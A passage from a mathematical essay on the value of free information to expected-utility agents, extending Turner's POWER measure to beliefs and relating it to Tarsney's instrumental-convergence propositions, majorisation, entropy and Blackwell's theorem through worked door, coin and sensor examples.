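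Their example has two hidden states and three useful options, whose payoffs in the two states are (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 2.5). The second option is the safe one, and it is best as long as the probability of the second state is between 1/3 and 4/5. An agent that thinks the states equally likely therefore gains nothing from an observation that moves this probability to 0.4 or 0.6. An observation that moves it to 0.2 or 0.8 is worth 0.2, because at 0.2 the first option has an expected payoff of 2.4 instead of 2, while at 0.8 nothing beats the safe option. Learning the state for certain is worth 0.75.

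The gain depends heavily on the starting belief. An agent that begins 90% sure of heads and reads the 80% sensor ends up either 97% or 69% sure of heads. Either way, it opens left if it prefers $x$ and right if it prefers $y$, so the sensor helps no goal. The same sensor, read at $b = 1/2$, helps every goal that isn't indifferent between the outcomes. De Lara and Gossner attribute the difference to the shape of the graph. At $b = 1/2$ the agent is undecided between two doors and the graph has a corner, so even slight evidence breaks the tie, and the gain grows in proportion to how far the belief moves. At $b = 0.9$ the graph is straight, and evidence is worth nothing unless it is strong enough to move the belief past the corner.

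Finite problems have these straight stretches because the agent has only finitely many plans. In his sketch, Ramsey assumed that the options vary continuously and the best choice shifts with the belief, which makes the graph strictly convex. For example, suppose the agent must state a probability for heads and loses the square of its error. Its optimal value is then $-b(1-b)$, which is strictly convex. At $b = 0.9$, reading the 80% sensor is worth about 0.015 to this agent but nothing to an agent that only has to pick a door.

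### Three problems, goal by goal

We can use the zero-gain condition to sort the goals in any small problem. In each problem below, the hidden fact is the result of a fair coin flip, which the agent may look at for free, and all rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

In the two-door problem, opening left is optimal at both posteriors only if $r_x \ge r_y$ and $r_y \ge r_x$, so only goals with $r_x = r_y$ gain nothing from the observation.

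The second adds the third door from earlier, whose known outcome is here called $w$. One third of goals rank $w$ highest, and these gain nothing from looking. The other goals gain because looking guarantees the better of $x$ and $y$.

The third is a room that may be locked. In hidden state A the agent can choose between $x$ and $y$. In hidden state B it ends up with $z$ whatever it does. An agent that hasn't looked can act as if the state were A, since its choice makes no difference in B. Looking therefore gains nothing for any goal, even though it removes all of the agent's uncertainty and tells it how much control it has. After looking, the agent's value is $\max(r_x, r_y)$ in A and $r_z$ in B, and the probability-weighted average of the two is the value it expected before it looked.

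The answer in the locked room depends on the agent having no other option. Suppose there is also a window that leads to $w$ in both states. The agent now wants to know whether the room is locked if $w$ is better than $z$ but worse than the better of $x$ and $y$, because it should try the doors in A and leave by the window in B. It also wants to know if $w$ is worse than $z$ but better than both $x$ and $y$. These two cases cover one goal in three.

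| Problem | Value without looking | Average value after looking | Goals that gain nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two doors | $\frac{r_x+r_y}{2}$ | $\max(r_x,r_y)$ | Ties only |
| Two doors and a door to $w$ | $\max(\frac{r_x+r_y}{2},\,r_w)$ | $\max(r_x,r_y,r_w)$ | 1/3 |
| Locked room | $\frac{\max(r_x,r_y)+r_z}{2}$ | The same | All |
| Locked room with a window to $w$ | $\max(\frac{\max(r_x,r_y)+r_z}{2},\,r_w)$ | $\frac{\max(r_x,r_y,r_w)+\max(r_z,r_w)}{2}$ | 2/3 |

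### Tarsney's random agents

Checking goals one at a time works for small problems. Tarsney offers a more general method, which examines the lotteries the agent can choose from instead of its goals. He represents a situation as a decision tree whose branches each end in one of a finite set of at least three outcomes. A strategy fixes a choice, possibly a random one, at every decision point, and so produces a lottery over outcomes. The agent has a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome and picks the strategy with the highest expected utility.

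To model ignorance about what the agent wants, Tarsney draws its utilities at random from a distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes must not change their probability. Every region of utility functions with positive volume must have positive probability. The utility functions that value all outcomes equally must together have probability zero. A random agent has utilities drawn from such a distribution and picks at random between options it values equally.

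He then defines three grades of instrumental convergence for a ranking of situations. When a random agent is offered two ranked situations, the ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher one as the lower one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher one with probability 1. Each definition requires this to hold for all distributions that meet the three conditions.

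In these terms, his Proposition 1 is that ranking situations by inclusion of their sets of lotteries is weakly convergent, and strictly convergent when the larger set contains something new. Weak convergence holds because extra lotteries can't lower an agent's maximum expected utility. To prove strict convergence, take a lottery $l$ that only the larger set contains. The smaller set is closed and convex, since agents may randomise, so a plane separates it from $l$, which gives a utility function under which $l$ is better than everything in the smaller set. Small changes to the utilities don't reverse this, so by the second condition a positive share of agents strictly prefer the larger set. The other agents are indifferent and choose at random.

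Proposition 2 uses a stronger relation, in which the smaller set lies in the interior of the larger one. From the best lottery in the smaller set, the agent can then move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more without leaving the larger set. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes therefore strictly prefers the larger set, so this ranking of situations is absolutely convergent.

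Both propositions apply to information because looking never removes a lottery from the agent's options. An agent with $n$ actions who looks first faces a chance event and then the same $n$-way choice. If it takes the same action whatever it sees, it gets, on average, exactly the lottery that action would have given without looking. In the two-door problem, always choosing "left" gives $x$ after heads and $y$ after tails, which averages to the original even chance of each. Tarsney concludes that the propositions "subsume the claim that information acquisition is a convergent instrumental goal".

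The conclusion is right in the weak sense, but that sense is easy to satisfy. In the locked room, looking at the coin doesn't change which lotteries are available, so a random agent is indifferent and looks half the time. Strict convergence requires the observation to make at least one new lottery available, and Tarsney claims only inclusion "at minimum". A random agent looks with probability 1/2 plus half the share of goals that benefit from looking. For the locked room with a window, that probability is 2/3.

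A critic might call such results trivial. Tarsney quotes Gallow's complaint that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, its usefulness is a tautology. Tarsney replies that the propositions also show when an agent would accept some risk to gain power, since an agent that strictly prefers the larger set will give something up for it. This is a fair defence for observations that strictly help a goal, but it doesn't apply to the locked room.

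Free observations avoid a difficulty that affects Tarsney's approach elsewhere. He proves that no complete ranking of situations is both weakly convergent and, wherever one situation ranks above another, strictly convergent. Suppose there are three outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out one outcome and then faces even odds on the other two. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with two of the three outcomes does better in the first situation, where it can get one of them with probability 1 rather than 4/5. An agent that is happy with only one outcome does better in the second, where it can get that outcome with probability 3/5 rather than 1/2. Which situation a random agent prefers therefore depends on how demanding agents tend to be. This dependence doesn't arise with a free observation,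 because the set of lotteries available after looking always includes the set available before.

### When nearly all goals gain

Neither proposition gives the exact condition under which the strict-gain claim is true. Inclusion is too weak, as the third door shows. The interior condition is stronger than necessary. A lottery in the interior must give every outcome some probability, so Proposition 2 doesn't cover an agent that can rule out even one outcome in its world without looking. It also doesn't cover the two-door problem if the world contains a third outcome behind neither door, even though nearly every goal gains in that case. Tarsney needs the stronger condition because he allows distributions in which ties are common. For example, agents drawn from a distribution may often care about a single outcome and value the rest equally. If that outcome is behind neither door, such an agent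 has no use for the coin.

When rewards are independent and uniform, ties have probability zero. Expected reward is linear in the lottery, so without a tie, a goal's best lottery is a corner of the available set. Each corner is also the unique best choice for a positive share of goals. The strict-gain claim is therefore true exactly when the agent, without looking, cannot obtain any corner of the set of lotteries it would have after looking. If it can obtain one, the goals for which that corner is best gain nothing.

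In the two-door problem, the set after looking is a line segment with corners "certainly $x$" and "certainly $y$", and an agent that hasn't looked can get only the midpoint. With the third door, the set after looking is a triangle, and the agent can get the corner "certainly $w$" without looking. In the locked room, the agent can get every corner without looking.

The claim fails if the agent can guarantee even one outcome in advance, because certainty of an outcome is always a corner. With $n$ outcomes and symmetric goals, at least one goal in $n$ gains nothing from the observation. An uncertain option can have the same effect. If the third door leads to $x$, $y$ or $w$ with equal probability whatever the coin shows, it guarantees no outcome but is still a corner. It is the best choice for the one goal in six where $w$ beats the better of $x$ and $y$ by more than the better beats the worse.

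If the agent collects rewards along the way, the same condition works with visit distributions in place of lotteries, as long as the agent has finitely many plans. The strict-gain claim is therefore true when the agent must act on the hidden fact to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is, and the observation is strong enough to change what it does. The average claim needs only one new corner, but it also depends on the sizes of the gains.

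### What the argument assumes

The informed agent must be able to do whatever it would have done without the observation, and must expect to do at least as well by doing so. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" before examining what the proof presupposes. Each premise below fails in at least one familiar kind of case.

- The agent maximises expected utility with precise probabilities and utilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem doesn't extend to agents whose beliefs or desires are imprecise, on the plausible decision theories for such agents.
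- The agent judges an act by what it would bring about, not by what the act is evidence of. Skyrms's counterexample is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a good predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she expects the agent to leave a second box, holding a thousand, on the table. An agent that treats its choices as evidence would refuse a free look into the closed box, because it expects to take both boxes after looking, which would be a sign that the closed one is empty.
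- The agent expects to update and choose well afterwards. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to insert a worm into his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows.
- The observation costs nothing. If reading the 80% sensor takes one step and $\gamma = 0.9$, a goal that rates $x$ at 0.9 and $y$ at 0.8 falls from 0.85 to about 0.79.
- The observation leaves the world as it was. In a film that Skyrms recalls, Costello makes sure that a vital match is dry by lighting it.
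- Only one agent is involved. Two heirs who would rather split an estate than gamble on it may agree to share while neither knows whom the will names, but once both have read it the winner has no reason to share.
- Nobody else sees the agent look. A guard who bolts both doors when he catches the agent checking the coin makes looking worse than guessing.

When there are several agents or an audience, the observation does harm through how other people respond to it. For an agent acting alone on a problem like the one at the doors, the remaining premises are mild, except the premise that the observation is free.

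### Whether capable agents must keep track of hidden facts

The no-loss claim implies that an agent can always use free information without doing worse. A partial converse would be that an agent that does well on enough goals must already be using that information. Several theorems from 2026 establish versions of this converse for partly observed worlds.

They build on a result for visible states from *General agents contain world models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025), which shows that an outsider can recover an agent's knowledge by offering it either-or goals. The agent's first action is a marker that commits it either to seeing a certain transition at most $k$ times in $n$ attempts or to seeing it more than $k$ times. If the transition has probability 0.35 and $n$ is 20, the best choice changes when $k$ goes from 6 to 7. The outsider can estimate the probability from where the agent switches,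 and the estimate improves as $n$ grows.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends this to hidden states and to agents that act partly at random. The result assumes a finite world in which every state is reachable from every other, and an agent that achieves more than half of the best possible success rate on every goal of depth $n$. An agent at half could choose between the marker actions by coin toss and reveal nothing. Under these assumptions, an outsider can estimate every transition probability with an error that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

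The theorem holds even when all states look alike to the agent, which Cifuentes admits is counterintuitive. He explains that an agent can satisfy these goals by acting at random after the first move, because in such a world it will eventually make all $n$ attempts by chance. It only has to know which first move to make. He adds that the result fails if goals concern observations instead of hidden states, and that it may fail if slow success counts for less. The theorem doesn't cover the two-door problem, because the agent cannot return from a terminal outcome. The knowledge it recovers is also knowledge of how the world works, which the agent at the doors already has, while the fact that agent lacks is about the present.

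*Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* gives a result closer to that kind of fact. Goyal and Yadav assume that the world can be reset, so an outsider can recreate a history and question the agent about it repeatedly. An agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must then encode a model that predicts its observations. Accepting beliefs near the target, instead of requiring exact resets, adds only a small error and greatly reduces the number of samples.

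*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) deals directly with present facts. In its setting, an agent with some history bets on whether a given event will be observed after a fixed series of actions. The agent's regret is the fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible, averaged over histories and bets. Suppose the agent at the doors has read the 80% sensor, the display has since gone blank, and the agent must bet on whether opening the left door will reveal $x$. The probability that it will is 0.8 after one report and 0.2 after the other. An agent that remembers the report wins 80% of the time. One whose memory treats the two histories as the same wins 50% on average, so its regret is $1 - 0.5/0.8 = 0.375$.

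Nayebi's memory theorem generalises this calculation. If an agent confuses such opposite pairs in a tenth of the cases tested, its average regret is at least 0.0375, so an agent with lower average regret must confuse them less often. The theorem doesn't require the agent to be optimal or to be good at every bet.

Nayebi also proves that an agent's bets at even odds, even if perfect, may not reveal its whole belief, because they show only whether each probability is above or below one half. To recover the probabilities themselves, he has the agent choose between betting on the event and betting on lotteries with known odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error in a recovered probability is at most 0.05.

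These results depend on the bets, much as the gain from an observation depends on the goal. Nayebi requires that a fair share of the bets be lopsided in each direction, because otherwise an agent that always gives the same answer could score well without any memory. He notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between histories that its goals never test. For example, an agent whose only goal ranks the third door's outcome highest could forget the coin and lose nothing. The histories in his setting also come from a fixed distribution, and the agent chooses only its bets, so the theorem doesn't establish whether the same agent would choose to observe if it could.

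## Averaging over goals to get the POWER of a belief

Going goal by goal shows which goals an observation helps. POWER combines all goals into one number. To extend it from states to beliefs, we put the belief $b$ in place of the state, and the reward the agent expects at $b$ in place of the state's reward:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(b,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(b,\gamma) - R\cdot b\big],\qquad R\cdot b = \sum_s b(s)R(s).$$

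Following Turner and colleagues, we require the distribution of goals $\mathcal{D}$ to be bounded, meaning that all rewards lie within some fixed range. Otherwise the average might not exist.

### Why POWER is convex in the belief

For each goal, $V^*_R$ is convex and $R\cdot b$ is linear, so their difference is convex. If $b = \lambda b_1 + (1-\lambda)b_2$, the difference at $b$ is therefore at most $\lambda$ times the difference at $b_1$ plus $1-\lambda$ times the difference at $b_2$. This inequality holds for every goal, so it still holds after we average over goals and multiply by the positive number $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. POWER is therefore convex in the belief for every bounded distribution of goals, and by Jensen's inequality a free observation never lowers expected POWER:

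$$\sum_o P(o)\,\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(b_o,\gamma) \;\ge\; \mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(b,\gamma).$$

Since $\mathcal{D}$ may put all its weight on one goal, this inequality includes the no-loss claim as a special case. The inequality assumes that $\mathcal{D}$ is the same before and after the observation. If agents that looked at the coin stopped caring about both outcomes, looking would lower the average.

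Another way to see the result is to treat each goal as a separate decision. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) considers someone who faces two separate decisions at once and receives the sum of their payoffs. The value function of the combined problem is the sum of the two value functions, so the gain from any piece of information is the sum of the two gains. Apart from the present reward and the rescaling, POWER is the optimal value of an agent that must write down a plan for every goal in $\mathcal{D}$ and then receives the average payoff.

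For independent and identically distributed rewards, Turner (2022) proves in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that the POWER of a state is at least the mean reward and at most the expected maximum of one draw per state. The lower bound also holds for beliefs, because a plan chosen without regard to the goal earns the mean reward on average, and the best plan for each goal earns at least that much. With uniform rewards, no belief has POWER below 1/2.

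A belief has the lowest possible POWER when every plan leads to the same visit distribution over hidden states. This is true for an agent at the two doors with an even belief and for one that knows it is in the locked room, but only the first could gain from information.

### A signal of accuracy q

At the two doors, a goal's optimal value is $\frac{r_x+r_y}{2} + |r_x-r_y|\,|b-\frac12|$. With independent uniform rewards, $(r_x+r_y)/2$ averages 1/2 and $|r_x-r_y|$ averages 1/3. Writing $m$ for the larger of $b$ and $1-b$, the probability of the likelier face, we get

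$$\mathrm{POWER}(b) = \frac12 + \frac13\Big|b-\frac12\Big| = \frac{1+m}{3}.$$

Suppose the agent starts with an even belief and reads a free sensor that reports the coin correctly with probability $q \ge 1/2$. Its belief in heads becomes $q$ or $1-q$, so $m = q$ whichever report arrives, and POWER becomes $(1+q)/3$. We can check this directly. The agent gets the outcome it prefers with probability $q$ and the other with probability $1-q$. The better of two uniform rewards averages 2/3 and the worse 1/3, so the agent's average reward is $\frac23 q + \frac13(1-q) = (1+q)/3$. POWER therefore rises from 1/2 for a useless sensor ($q = 1/2$) to 2/3 for a perfect one. The 80% sensor gives 0.6.

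If the agent already thinks heads has probability $b > 1/2$, its average POWER after the reading is $(1+\max(b,q))/3$, so the sensor adds nothing unless its reliability $q$ exceeds $b$. A second, independent reading of the 80% sensor therefore doesn't raise average POWER by itself. After one report the agent is 80% sure, and a second report either makes it 94% sure or takes it back to 50%, which leaves average POWER at 0.6. A third reading does help, because the agent can then follow the majority, which is right 89.6% of the time and raises average POWER to about 0.63.

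The graph of POWER in this problem is as angular as the graphs for single goals, because every goal changes doors at the same belief, $b = 1/2$. When goals switch at different beliefs, averaging smooths the graph. Add the third door, which always leads to $w$. For an agent whose best other option is worth $s$, having the third door as well is worth $(1+s^2)/2$ on average over $r_w$, and averaging this over $r_x$ and $r_y$ gives

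$$\mathrm{POWER}(b) = \frac{7+m+m^2}{12}.$$

This function is strictly convex, so any free observation that might change the agent's belief raises its expected POWER. When the agent is 90% sure of heads, the 80% sensor adds about 0.001, although it added nothing with two doors. The whole gain comes from the few goals that were close to switching between $w$ and another door.

### Expected POWER and realised POWER

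Convexity is a claim about the average over posteriors. After a particular observation, POWER can be lower than before. In the locked-room problem, let $p$ be the probability of state A, where the agent can choose between two outcomes. Its average value is

$$\frac23\,p + \frac12\,(1-p) = \frac12 + \frac p6.$$

A belief that gives A and B equal probability has POWER 7/12, certainty of A has 2/3, and certainty of B has 1/2. If an agent with the first belief checks and finds the room locked, it removes all its uncertainty, but its POWER falls from 7/12 to 1/2.

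The discovery took no option away, since the agent never had a choice in B. The POWER of a belief is an expectation under that belief, and it can be wrong in a particular case. Suppose the 80% sensor at the two doors gives a false report. The agent's POWER rises from 1/2 to 0.6, but it will open the wrong door and get an average reward of 1/3. If the report is true, the agent gets 2/3 on average. Weighted by how often each happens, these averages come to 0.6.

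POWER can fall by chance even when the agent sees every state. Turner gives an example in which every action from a state leads with equal probability to a state with high POWER or one with low POWER. When the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, the first state's POWER is halfway between the other two, so the agent's POWER rises or falls by chance when it moves. For this reason, Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more POWER than another when the state it leads to has at least as much POWER on average.

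If an agent can either look or wait, and each takes one step and changes nothing else, then by convexity looking seeks at least as much POWER as waiting under this definition. In the locked room, the two seek equal POWER.

The change in POWER after a given observation has two parts, which we can separate with a tool from *Informational Substitutes* (2017), the Bregman divergence. Draw the tangent to the graph of POWER at the agent's present belief $b$, and let $g$ be its slope. Then

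$$\mathrm{POWER}(b_o) - \mathrm{POWER}(b) = g\cdot(b_o - b) + D(b_o, b),$$

where the divergence $D(b_o,b)$ is the height of the graph above the tangent at $b_o$. The first term is good or bad news about the situation the agent is in. It averages to zero because the posteriors average to $b$. The divergence is never negative, because a convex graph never falls below its tangent, and its average is the expected gain from the observation.

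The locked-room problem with a window that leads to $w$ has both parts. The $(1+s^2)/2$ formula gives its POWER as $\frac23 + \frac{p^2}{12}$. When an agent with an even belief learns the hidden state, the changes are as follows.

| Problem and discovery | News | Divergence | Change in POWER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two doors, heads or tails | 0 | 1/6 | +1/6 |
| Locked room, state A | +1/12 | 0 | +1/12 |
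| Locked room, state B | −1/12 | 0 | −1/12 |
| Locked room with a window, state A | +1/24 | 1/48 | +1/16 |
| Locked room with a window, state B | −1/24 | 1/48 | −1/48 |

(The two-door graph has a corner at the even belief, so it has many tangents there, and the table uses the flat one.) In the last row, learning the truth helps the agent choose between the doors and the window, but the bad news outweighs that benefit.

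### When a sharper belief has more POWER

The sharpness claim, that a more certain belief has more POWER, is false for the locked room but true if the hidden states are interchangeable. Suppose the agent might be in any of $n$ hidden states, and permuting their probabilities never changes average optimal value. If these states also have the same mean reward, POWER subtracts the same present reward at every belief, so permuting the probabilities doesn't change POWER either.

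The two-door problem meets this condition. Swapping the probabilities of heads and tails changes which door is better for a given goal but not how good the better door is. In the locked room, swapping the probabilities of A and B changes POWER from $\frac12+\frac p6$ to $\frac12+\frac{1-p}6$.

We also need to define "sharper" exactly. Belief $c$ majorises belief $b$ if, for every $k$, the $k$ largest probabilities in $c$ add up to at least as much as the $k$ largest in $b$. Brandsen, Geng and Gour (2021) explain this with a guessing game in *What is Entropy?*. A player names $k$ faces of a loaded die and wins if one of them comes up. One die majorises another if it gives the player at least as good a chance of winning for every $k$. For example, $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ majorises $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, because the player wins with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5 with one guess and 0.9 instead of 0.8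 with two.

A standard theorem says that $c$ majorises $b$ exactly when $b$ is a weighted average of reorderings of $c$. In the example,

$$(0.5, 0.3, 0.2) = 0.8\,(0.6, 0.3, 0.1) + 0.2\,(0.1, 0.3, 0.6).$$

The proof that $c$ has at least as much POWER now takes one line. Write $b = \sum_k \lambda_k\,\pi_k c$, where each $\pi_k$ is a permutation of the hidden states and the weights $\lambda_k$ add up to one. Then

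$$\mathrm{POWER}(b) \;\le\; \sum_k \lambda_k\,\mathrm{POWER}(\pi_k c) \;=\; \mathrm{POWER}(c).$$

The inequality follows from convexity, and the equality follows from the symmetry condition. A function that preserves the majorisation order in this way is called Schur-convex. *Majorization* (2008), a survey of the subject, describes such functions as increasing with dispersion.

The symmetry condition cannot be weakened, because a convex function is Schur-convex exactly when it is symmetric (*Convex Graph Invariants*, 2010). A belief and any reordering of it majorise each other, so a Schur-convex function must give them the same value.

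To see the result at work with three hidden states, suppose there are three closed boxes. One contains $x$ and the other two contain $y$, and the agent opens one box and keeps what it finds forever. Let $c_1$ be the probability that $x$ is in the likeliest box and $c_3$ the probability that it is in the least likely one. An agent that prefers $x$ opens the likeliest box and gets $x$ with probability $c_1$. An agent that prefers $y$ opens the least likely box and gets $y$ with probability $1-c_3$. Half of all goals are of each kind when rewards are independent and uniform, so

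$$\mathrm{POWER} = \frac12\cdot\frac{1+c_1}{3} + \frac12\cdot\frac{2-c_3}{3} = \frac12 + \frac{c_1-c_3}{6}.$$

This gives about 0.58 for $(0.6,0.3,0.1)$ and 0.55 for $(0.5,0.3,0.2)$, as majorisation requires.

Every belief majorises the uniform belief, and certainty majorises every belief. So in a symmetric problem, an agent that starts with a uniform belief cannot lose POWER from its first observation, and no agent can lose POWER by learning the hidden state for certain. A partly sure agent can lose POWER if an observation makes it less sure. In the two-door problem, an agent that is 80% sure of heads returns to an even belief if the 80% sensor reports tails, and its POWER drops from 0.6 to 0.5.

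Full symmetry is a demanding condition, and Turner and colleagues say the symmetries that some of their results need are hard to satisfy. But the proof still works when only some permutations leave POWER unchanged, if $b$ is an average of the reorderings of $c$ that those permutations produce. Suppose a hidden coin decides which of the two doors in the open room leads to $x$. The hidden states are "open and heads", "open and tails" and "locked", and only the first two are interchangeable. If the room has a 50% chance of being locked, the belief $(0.4, 0.1, 0.5)$ has POWER 0.55 and $(0.25, 0.25, 0.5)$ has POWER 0.5. Being surer about the coin raises POWER as long as the probability of "locked" stays fixed, but being surer that the room is locked may lower it.

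### Why lower entropy is not enough

A belief with lower Shannon entropy does not always have more POWER. Shannon entropy, $-\sum_s b(s)\log_2 b(s)$, is a common measure of uncertainty that is zero when the agent is certain and largest when all states are equally likely. In the locked room, certainty of B has an entropy of zero and the even belief has an entropy of one bit, but the even belief has more POWER.

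That counterexample depends on the room's lack of symmetry. With two hidden states and full symmetry, entropy gives the right order because it agrees with majorisation, as Hack, Braun and Gottwald (2022) point out in *Majorization requires infinitely many second laws*. With three or more states, entropy can fail even under full symmetry. Hack et al. and Brandsen et al. both use the pair $(2/3, 1/6, 1/6)$ and $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$, neither of which majorises the other. The first is better for a player with one guess, and the second for a player with two.

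In the box problem, an agent whose goal favors $x$ is like a player with one guess. An agent whose goal favors $y$ only has to avoid one box, which is as easy as winning with two guesses. The table adds a third belief for comparison.

| Belief about where $x$ is | Entropy in bits | Chance of getting $x$ if preferred | Chance of getting $y$ if preferred | POWER, uniform rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
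| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.583 |
| (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) | 1.25 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.583 |
| (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) | 1.18 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.592 |

The belief in the top row has the lowest entropy of the three, but the one in the bottom row has more POWER. The bottom belief majorises the middle one, so it has at least as much POWER for every distribution of rewards over $x$ and $y$.

Comparing the top two rows is harder, because the answer depends on what agents tend to want. Their POWER is equal when both rewards are uniform. If $y$ is worth nothing and $x$ has a uniform reward, the middle belief has more POWER, 1/3 against 1/4. If $x$ is worth nothing and $y$ has a uniform reward, the top belief has more, 1/2 against 5/12. Tarsney's ranking of situations also depends on what agents want.

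Replacing Shannon entropy with a short list of other entropies doesn't solve the problem. Hack and colleagues define an entropy-like function as one that strictly changes whenever one distribution strictly majorises another. They prove that when there are enough states, no finite list of such functions can reproduce the majorisation order. The sums of the $k$ largest probabilities, for $k$ from 1 to $n-1$, do reproduce it, but none of them is entropy-like, because each can stay the same while the belief becomes sharper.

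A more useful measure of uncertainty comes from the decision problem itself. Let the shortfall of a belief be the POWER it lacks because the present state is hidden:

$$\sum_s b(s)\,\mathrm{POWER}(\text{certainty of } s) - \mathrm{POWER}(b).$$

The shortfall is concave in the belief and is zero when the agent is certain. The expected gain in POWER from any free observation equals the expected fall in the shortfall. At the two doors, the shortfall is $(1-m)/3$, one third of the chance that the agent's best guess about the coin is wrong. In the locked room with a window, it is $p(1-p)/12$.

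Entropy is also a shortfall, but for a different problem, in which the agent assigns a probability to each state and scores the logarithm of the probability it gave the true one. According to *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), Frankel and Kamenica showed in 2019 that every concave measure that is zero at certainty is the shortfall for some decision problem. An agent that isn't scored by the logarithm has no reason to use entropy. In the locked room without a window, for example, the shortfall is zero at every belief, however high its entropy.

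## Ranking two sources of information

Entropy doesn't always rank beliefs by POWER, and it can also be a poor guide for choosing between two sensors. Any free sensor is at least as good as none, but this doesn't settle which of two sensors is better. We commonly compare them by whether one is a degraded version of the other (the Blackwell order), how many bits of information each provides, or how much each raises average optimal value. These three methods can give different answers even when the sensors only measure a single coin.

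### Two sensors for one coin

An agent stands at the two doors, believes the coin is equally likely to show either face, and may read one of two free sensors. The noisy sensor is the 80% sensor from the earlier examples. The patchy sensor shows the true face half the time, at random, and otherwise stays blank.

Information gain is the expected decrease in Shannon entropy. The agent starts with one bit of uncertainty. After a noisy report it is 80% sure of one face, which leaves 0.722 bits, so the noisy sensor provides 0.278 bits. The patchy sensor removes all the uncertainty half the time, so it provides 0.5 bits.

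Take the goal that values $x$ at 1 and $y$ at 0. With the noisy sensor, the agent gets $x$ with probability 0.8. With the patchy sensor, it gets $x$ for certain half the time and guesses the other half, so it gets $x$ with probability 0.75. The noisy sensor is therefore better for this goal, even though it provides fewer bits.

Adding the third door, with its known outcome $w$ now worth 0.9, reverses the ranking of the two sensors. With the noisy sensor, the agent is only 80% sure of the coin, which no longer justifies opening either of the other doors, so it takes $w$ whatever the sensor reports and gets 0.90. With the patchy sensor, the agent gets 1 when it sees the coin and 0.9 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.95.

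| Measure, starting from an even belief | Noisy sensor | Patchy sensor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information gain in bits | 0.278 | 0.500 |
| Value for $x = 1$, $y = 0$, two doors | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Value for the same goal with a known door worth 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| POWER, two doors, uniform rewards | 0.600 | 0.583 |

The last row uses the formula $(1+q)/3$ for a sensor of accuracy $q$. The patchy sensor's entry is the average of 2/3, for when the agent sees the coin, and 1/2, for when it doesn't.

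### Blackwell's theorem

We can write a sensor as a matrix with one row for each hidden state and one column for each observation. Each entry is the probability of that observation in that state. With rows for heads and tails, and with the patchy sensor's blank in the middle column, the two sensors are

$$B_{\text{noisy}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_{\text{patchy}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

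Sensor $A$ ranks at least as high as sensor $B$ in the Blackwell order if $B = AR$ for some matrix $R$ whose rows are probability distributions. The matrix $R$ describes the added noise by giving the probability of replacing each observation from $A$ with each observation from $B$.

For example, if we toss a fair coin whenever the patchy sensor is blank and report the result, we get a sensor that is right 75% of the time, so the patchy sensor ranks above a 75% sensor. It doesn't rank above the 80% sensor, because no way of filling in the blanks is right more than 75% of the time. The 80% sensor doesn't rank above the patchy one either, because the agent can never be certain from its reports, so the two are unranked. If the patchy sensor worked 60% of the time, filling in its blanks by coin toss would give exactly the 80% sensor, so the patchy sensor would be at least as good for every goal.

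Blackwell's theorem is that $A$ ranks at least as high as $B$ in this sense exactly when $A$ is at least as good as $B$ in every decision problem. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) introduced a method for comparing experiments, which Sherman and Stein then proved equivalent to an older method for experiments with finitely many outcomes. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof without that restriction.

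One direction is easy to prove. If $B$ is $A$ plus noise, an agent with $A$ can add the noise itself and then act as it would have with $B$. It can therefore do at least as well with $A$, and may do better by using $A$ directly. The result also follows from Jensen's inequality, because each posterior from $B$ is a weighted average of posteriors from $A$.

The other direction takes a sensor $B$ that $A$ cannot imitate and constructs a decision problem in which $B$ is strictly better. The matrices $AR$, for all possible $R$, form a closed convex set that doesn't contain $B$. A plane therefore separates $B$ from the set, which means that there are numbers $W(s,o)$ with

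$$\sum_{s,o} W(s,o)\,B(s,o) \;>\; \max_R \sum_{s,o} W(s,o)\,(AR)(s,o).$$

Suppose the agent has one option for each observation $o$ that $B$ can produce, and option $o$ has payoff $W(s,o)/b(s)$ in state $s$, where $b$ is a belief that gives every state positive probability. The left side is the expected payoff of an agent that reads $B$ and takes option $o$ after observing $o$. The right side is the highest expected payoff an agent reading $A$ can get, because $R$ is a rule for choosing an option after each observation from $A$. So $B$ is strictly better in this problem.

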